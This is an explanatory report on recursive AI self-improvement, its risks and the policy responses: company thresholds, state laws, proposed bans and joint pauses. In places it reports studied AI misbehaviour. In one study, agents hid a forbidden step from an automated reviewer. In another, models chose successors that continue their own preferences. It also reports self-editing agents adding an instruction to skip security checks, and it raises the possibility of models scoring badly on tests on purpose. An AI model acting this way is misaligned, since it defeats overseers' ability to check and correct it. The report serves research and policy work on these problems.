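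Partial repair is also possible. If each generation restores a fixed share of whatever is missing, then:

**new share = 0.9 × old share + repair rate × (1 − 0.9 × old share)**

| Repair rate | Left after 5 generations | Left after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 77% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even a modest repair rate eventually stops the decline, but the model doing the repairs may have the same fault. Suppose the repair rate falls in proportion to the safety that remains. If the rate starts at 20%, safety levels off at 56% instead of 71%. If it starts at 10%, safety eventually falls to zero.

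This can happen under partial RSI, since models already help train other models. Full RSI makes the problem more serious because it removes the researchers who might notice a fault, and it could also produce more generations of models each year.

### Evidence from repeated updates

In experiments, self-improvement has both reduced models' alignment and restored it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the largest losses. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given an extra cue, and the student learns to make the same predictions without it. The student then becomes the next teacher.

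The researchers started with 20 harmful requests that the models handled safely, and used the single word "Excellent" as the cue. They then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests. Compliance rose from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in another, while their mathematical ability stayed intact. The increase was greater in larger models. Compliance also rose, to as much as 64%, when a simulated user gave polite feedback that praised the model's refusals.

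Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the opening words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. This fits with *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which suggests that safety training is often shallow and easy to erode.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the stage of training at which harmful behaviour scored highest. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, although the researchers could find harmless ones that did by searching for them. They tested only two families of models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and did not select for safety between rounds, as a company might.

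An agent can also become less safe while its model's weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save notes from harmless tasks and consult them later. All seven models they tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one web-browsing test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the same amount of other text instead of notes had little effect.

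The notes recorded how to complete tasks, which made the agents more inclined to act. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused some harmless requests. Safety did not recover by itself as the agents gained experience. Deleting the notes should restore it, since the weights had not changed.

Pu and colleagues describe a clearer case of inheritance in Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own editing procedure. When researchers gave it tasks that rewarded skipping a security check on websites, it added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

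The same survey reports evidence that self-improvement can repair a model's safety. A method called ReSI accepts the version with the largest safety gain, provided it still answers harmless requests and follows instructions well enough. Four models became safer this way, but each went through only one to three accepted rounds.

In the simulated populations of *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), combining better evaluators with adaptive tests stopped deceptive beliefs from taking over and avoided a large loss in performance, while no single measure did both.

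Safety therefore tends to decline when nothing selects for it, and selection can reverse the decline for at least a few rounds. Nobody has shown that the reversal lasts through a long series of increasingly capable models. Gong and colleagues also warn that several descendants may share a fault without having inherited it, and that a fault testers discover late may have been there from the start.

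A model might also prefer successors that resemble it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's goals or its whole model family. The statements contained no preferences or plans. Each model then chose the settings for a more capable successor. The original models usually (96% of the time) chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goals or preferences chose to make the successor their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time.

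The answers depended heavily on the options. In another scenario that offered no successor that would follow the operator, the original models kept their own preferences in the successor 98% of the time. These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do with real training code.

### Review that becomes a formality

People can fix a fault only if someone notices it. If a team can carefully review 50 changes a week and its AI agents produce 400, the team can either review one in eight carefully or spend an eighth of the usual time on each. Either way, it can still record all 400 as approved.

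Partial RSI is enough to make human review a bottleneck, as it already is at Anthropic. Under full RSI, people might still approve each step without understanding it. Conitzer worries that they would let the process continue because the AI argued that doing so was safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges rarely overrule a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it harder to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment of an even more capable one.

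AI can do some of the review, but a reviewer built from the same model may miss the same errors. A system that revises its own improvement procedure can also weaken the checks. Gong and colleagues point out that one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, whereas a change that lets new skills bypass security checks affects many later updates.

### Capabilities that outsiders do not know about

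Companies use new models internally before they release them, and partial RSI makes this delay a bigger problem because more progress happens during it. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month delay covers as much progress as eight months did before. Partial RSI also gives a company a reason to keep its best model for research, where it may be worth more than as a product. Under full RSI, a company could go through several generations of models before it released any of them.

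Mythos Preview found many software vulnerabilities. If only one company knew that a model could do this, everyone else would have no reason to hurry to fix their software. Outsiders also cannot easily investigate. Conitzer had no access to the newest internal models, and even METR could not publish most of its strongest evidence about Anthropic.

### A lead that compounds

Suppose one laboratory is always six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes it four times as capable. Partial RSI can widen the gap in this way, but only if progress accelerates. Rivals can close the gap by copying, as Hanson argued in 2008.

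A large lead in AI could give a company or government unusual power over others. Full RSI would add to that power because the leader would need fewer staff, and so would depend less on the cooperation of people who might object. The prospect of such a lead also makes it harder to slow down because, as Anthropic notes, whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

People could also lose power without any company or government seizing it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions gradually delegating decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back. Delegation does not lead to this loss of power as long as people keep the right to decide and a practical way to replace the system.

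### Slow parts of the world

One reply to these worries is that much of the world cannot speed up. For example, Anthropic says that learning what a drug does over decades of use still takes decades, and that elections cannot be held before a constitution allows them. Experiments may also have to wait for computing power. Anthropic argues that such bottlenecks will still set the pace of change for most people.

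This is a good argument against expecting an AI to transform industry within weeks of surpassing its designers. Conitzer's second level would arrive more slowly because factories take time to build. Such delays give less protection against harms that spread through software. Elections and lawmaking also stay slow, so the response to economic change would be delayed along with the change itself.

Human extinction is also far more extreme than severe harm. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts it has to explain separately why efforts to intervene, adapt and recover would all fail.

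### AI that does safety research

AI can also speed up work on safety, which might let repairs keep pace with new faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattering agreement with users. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models, and saw their scores on three to five benchmarks.

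The best-scoring method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by hiding a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer, so the true rate may be higher.

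In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 developed safety training for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained this way came close to the finished model's scores on the ten problems. This is some evidence that a weaker model can fix a stronger one's faults, at least when a benchmark can measure them.

### Why automating it may be harder

Deciding whether to trust a new model involves more than fixing measurable faults. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate how likely it is that the next generation is not secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it.

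Researchers cannot safely test a very capable model in situations where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. People often make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and agents trained to win human approval will learn the same mistakes.

The researchers then have to combine the evidence. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes reduce the probability of danger to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a dangerous model would pass every test if the assumption were false. The probability of danger is then about 9%. Researchers who treated the tests as independent would underestimate that probability by a factor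 of nearly a hundred, even though no single test result is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes would be harder to find in AI research than in human research:

- Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people would not expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test", for instance, and so alert the model it is testing.
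- Agents built from the same model share blind spots.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Here, people might correct them only after deploying a dangerous model. The paper discusses two remedies. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither is ready, and existing methods for the second have no good way to combine related pieces of evidence.

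This is an argument rather than a measured result, and human safety research has many of the same problems. The argument is compatible with the results of Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who chose problems with benchmarks partly because of this concern. AI seems likely to speed up repairing known, measurable faults much more than deciding whether to trust a successor.

Conitzer's more basic objection to full automation is that if people hand over all alignment research, building the AI that does it is their last alignment work, and they have to get it right without understanding what might go wrong. He thinks automated safety research would be better than nothing if RSI went ahead, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

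### Whether to start when a rival might

People who think RSI is too risky may still start it because they expect someone else to. Conitzer models this as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. A player who starts RSI gains 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players.

If the risks add up, two processes cause damage of 2*r*. The risk may instead be all-or-nothing, meaning that RSI is either disastrous no matter who starts it or safe, so a second process adds no danger. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

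| Risk | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, risks add | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, risks add | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks add | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, shared all-or-nothing risk | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When risks add, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is 1/4, both players start and both benefit. If *r* is 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2, whereas they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is 3/2, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither should start even if the other does.

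With a shared risk of 3/2, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. If the other holds back, starting leaves a player worse off by 1/2. If the other starts, the danger exists anyway, so a player gains the benefit by starting too. The situation is therefore stable when both hold back and when both start, although both are better off holding back.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may if the other already does. He suggests they could get into this situation gradually, if small candles had always been safe and only large ones were now on sale. AI companies may likewise be continuing a race that began when the risks were lower.

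In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back is not enough, because each side gains 1/4 by breaking it. An agreement would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than that gain. If the risks add and *r* is 3/2, no treaty is necessary, but both sides must know how great the risk is, because a company that wrongly believes *r* is 3/4 will start.

In the coordination problem, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so both need reassurance. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if the chance that the other will start is below one in three. Inspections could therefore work without penalties, by showing each side that the other has not started.

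Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between risks that add fully and risks that do not add at all. The game also leaves out the fear of falling behind. If the side that held back lost more than an extra 1/2 when its rival went ahead, even the game in which neither side should start would become a coordination problem. A compounding lead could make the loss that large.

The players in the game also face a single decision, whereas partial RSI develops one model at a time and has no obvious starting point. Conitzer notes that people could create such a point by clearly defining a red line.

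## Rules and oversight proposed for self-improving AI

Some AI companies already set limits on self-improvement in their safety policies, and members of the US Congress want to ban systems that exceed such limits. Other proposals would require companies to report how far AI has automated their research, or would have several countries pause together. Most of these ideas depend on someone recognising recursive self-improvement in time to act on it.

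### Company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

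1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

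Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one year would bring an 81-fold gain. METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace would mean a 65-fold gain, just short of the 81-fold threshold. But METR considered multiples from 1.3 to 3 plausible, which would mean gains from 17-fold to 729-fold.

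Anthropic revised the threshold in July to settle a difficult case. If ideas became so hard to find that people alone would progress at half the old pace, AI could double the speed of research and models would still improve no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because rising difficulty might keep cancelling AI's contribution. It wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admits has been difficult to define in practice.

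A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses the worry that institutions will run out of time. It could miss a company where AI does most of the research but progress continues at an ordinary pace, even though faults could still pass from one model to the next. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained.

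The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set two capability levels for AI research.

| Company | Lower level | Upper level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stronger security at the lower level, and a halt to development at the upper level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
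| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | None | Full replacement of its researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and public reports |

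These thresholds are set at very different speeds. A company that improved its models three times as fast as in 2024 could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's upper one. OpenAI's halt is the strictest consequence on paper, but its framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

### What Anthropic has promised to do

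Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It would test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings in risk reports, which an outside expert would review.

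Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says every developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Developers should also consider that AI may have tampered with the evidence for these arguments. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

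Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. In 2024 the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic still promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but its own protections are worse. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, when companies are most tempted to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

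### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

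The question then came up in Anthropic's share listing. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1* (2026), which informs investors about its business and risks, on 26 October and amended it twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares the versions with Anthropic's other statements.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Not crossed |
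| 2 November | First amendment to the share-listing document | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly crossed by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not crossed it, but the assessment is uncertain |
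| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Cotra relies on METR's two main findings, that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is now the main reason. These findings match the first two conditions if METR's central estimate is right. The third condition, that even greater acceleration is likely, needs a further argument, and Cotra expects the gains to compound.

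The last two statements in the table are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. This makes sense because benchmark scores rise only after the research that improved them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would act late. Anthropic acknowledged in the share-listing document that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

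Relying on expectations also makes the decision hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing them. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

The decision's effect is unclear. Anthropic's firmest duties apply to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. One of these duties is to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering such a model. If Anthropic expects to cross the threshold but no current model has done so, it can say it has met the threshold without yet triggering that duty. In November it was still evaluating the implications.

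METR and Anthropic were still unsure in November whether the company had crossed a threshold in July. A threshold like this therefore gives little warning, and it is more useful if the company prepares its safeguards well before it expects to need them.

### What companies could report

Disclosure requires less agreement about RSI than a threshold does, since people can report a number without deciding whether it is dangerous. Several indicators would help to answer the questions that Anthropic's published figures leave open:

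| Indicator | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement, including unreleased models | Whether progress is accelerating | It lags behind the research and depends on benchmarks |
| Share of research that AI does | How much people still contribute | It does not measure speed |
| Share of AI's changes that people examine carefully | Whether review has become a formality | Companies can easily record approvals that took seconds |
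| Time between internal use and public release | How far outsiders' knowledge is out of date | It may reveal product plans |
| Computing power used for experiments, AI agents and safety | Whether gains come from better models or from running more copies | Competitors could learn from it |
| Forecasts for the next models | Whether a threshold is close | Outsiders cannot easily check them |

Companies could publish the first two without telling competitors much about their methods, but the last two are more sensitive. Anthropic says the evidence it redacted could speed up other developers. If the same is true of these figures, publishing them in full would worsen the race that disclosure is supposed to make safer. Regulators or independent reviewers could instead examine them in confidence and publish their conclusions.

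This has worked on a small scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from some exceptions that the report notes. METR's later assessment of Anthropic was much more heavily redacted, perhaps because studying research speed requires more of the information that competitors want.

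Outside reviewers can also identify when a company's argument doesn't adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, although METR accepted the claim for other reasons. But such reviews are mostly voluntary, and METR depends on companies for access.

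How often companies report on risks matters more as AI progress speeds up. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already publicly analysed.

### What existing law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating models that a company uses only internally. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

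New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a payments-industry publication, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028.

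These laws focus on catastrophic risks and safety incidents. A company whose models began to improve twice as fast might have no incident to report. It could mention the change in its framework or risk assessments, but the public might learn little about how large the change was.

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that developers place on the market. Its preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is unclear how this applies to a model that a company never releases. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

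The laws could cover RSI better without a new definition of it. A regulator could ask the same companies to add the pace of improvement and the share of research done by AI to the summaries they already send. The state would then have figures from several companies over several years, which researchers currently lack.

### Bans and the problem of definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate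 death penalty".

The bill also covers systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability of systems to modify their own functions as one example. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

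A university team might train a chess program by self-play, using software that trains 50 copies of the neural network every night with different learning rates and uses the best copy to generate the next day's games. If students used to choose the learning rate by hand, the software has automated a small part of AI research. The program also changes its own weights, and so arguably its own functions. A court might decide that the law doesn't cover a chess program because it could never lead to superintelligence. But the penalties also cover reckless violations, so the university's lawyers might advise the team not to risk it.

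A narrower ban could apply only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The AI is working on a general-purpose model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power.
2. The AI chooses changes to how developers build that model, and the changes last.
3. The resulting model goes on to choose changes to its own successor.
4. No person with the authority to stop a change examines it before it takes effect.

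The chess program does not meet the first condition. Anthropic's research as of 2026 would probably not meet the fourth, since people there still set directions and review much of the work. The ban would therefore cover full RSI and cases close to it, but not current practice. It also would not require proof that each improvement makes the next one easier. That would be a more accurate test of recursion, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove it, since very few researchers have managed to measure it even in small experiments.

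The narrower ban is easier to evade. A company could employ someone to approve changes without understanding them, or develop its methods on models just below the size limit. Inspectors could check how long reviewers spend on each change and which ones they reject, but the law would then need a regulator with access to the company's records.

A narrow ban would also disappoint people who think partial RSI is already dangerous. According to Reason, the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw current systems, which may be what some supporters want. The choice of definition therefore depends on whether lawmakers want to stop what AI companies already do or only what they have not yet achieved.

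Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would stop RSI from continuing unchecked until people have better control of it. He hopes it might attract some Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna has planned another bill. *"Civilizational extinction risk"* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Both bills would need to define what counts as self-improvement.

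### A legal speed limit

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A speed limit applies to fast progress from any cause, so it does not require a definition of RSI, but it does require a reliable way to measure the pace of progress. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. If the limit were twice the earlier pace, the company and the regulator could each choose a reasonable method and reach opposite conclusions. A company might also deliberately score badly on the official tests or train less on the skills they measure. Evaluators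 inside the company could notice some of this, which is a good reason to combine the two powers.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if AI keeps improving at twice its old pace.

### The case for a joint pause

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause advanced AI development, so that society and alignment research can keep up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less, because another company would take the lead and the wider public discussion would still not happen.

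A pause would need the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country. They would have to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Such checks matter even to a company that wants to stop because, as Conitzer's game shows, a small chance that a rival is secretly continuing may make stopping seem unwise.

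*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's document for investors as saying that most of the slowdown has to be industry-wide, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop of self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would slow down only together with others, but this business plan gives it a strong reason to find any particular agreement inadequate.

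### Delays that one company can make alone

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new leading models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research.

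In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible because the delay applies to one training run at one company, whose researchers can keep looking for better methods while other companies carry on as before. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so it has the same uncertainties as the group's forecasts. It also doesn't measure the delay's main purpose, which is to allow six weeks of work on security. That work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

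The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more if it became permanent, because it would slow every round of the loop. In the earlier example from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, where an extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, adding 14 days to each six-month cycle raises that minimum to 3.9 years. The effect is small, and it would be smaller if researchers could do nearly as much with the previous model while they waited.

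### How to check that others have stopped

Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and chips and data centres have many legitimate uses. It also says that verifying that there are no violations is harder than detecting one. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

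RSI makes this harder because much of the work happens outside large training runs, with agents writing code and running small experiments on the same chips that serve customers. An inspector might see that a data centre was busy but not know whether its AI was answering customers' questions or redesigning its own training.

A pause that covered only large training runs would let algorithmic improvements accumulate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued through a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards could achieve as much as a run before the pause with three times the computing power. To prevent this jump in progress, an agreement would also have to limit research, which is the hardest part to observe.

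Inspectors could start with what is easier to see, such as the number of chips in each large data centre, the power they use and records of what they ran. Anthropic plans to keep detailed logs of its own AI development, which might help if outsiders could confirm they were complete. These methods would work better for large companies than for secret projects, although a secret project would also need many chips to keep up with the leaders.

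Politics may be as big an obstacle to oversight as technology. Roll Call reports that at the United Nations in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China. Khanna, by contrast, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The objection is strong against a long pause by one country if its rivals are close behind and less careful. It is weaker against a joint pause that each side can verify, and it does not apply to disclosure rules that keep sensitive details confidential. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the US government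 to seek international agreements, but the US pause would not depend on them.

A pause would also delay benefits, including any medical treatments that more capable AI would lead to. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about its potential for medical breakthroughs. People could keep adopting existing models, and Anthropic expects major changes even if those models never improve. A pause would therefore do less harm, but it would still delay some benefits, especially in fields where current models are not good enough. How much delay is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how much the extra time would reduce the danger.

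Finally, the evidence of self-improvement may be too weak to justify strict rules. METR's assessment covers only one company, and the true acceleration there could be much smaller than a doubling. Supporters of regulation can reply that better evidence may come too late, because most indicators lag behind the research. This reply is stronger for some measures than for others. Reporting rules are a relatively light burden and would produce the missing evidence, so they make sense even if RSI turns out to be weak. Developing verification methods also makes sense, because nobody has to use them, and a pause may be impossible if they don't exist when people want one. A criminal ban on current practices would do much more harm if the fears prove wrong, so it needs stronger evidence.
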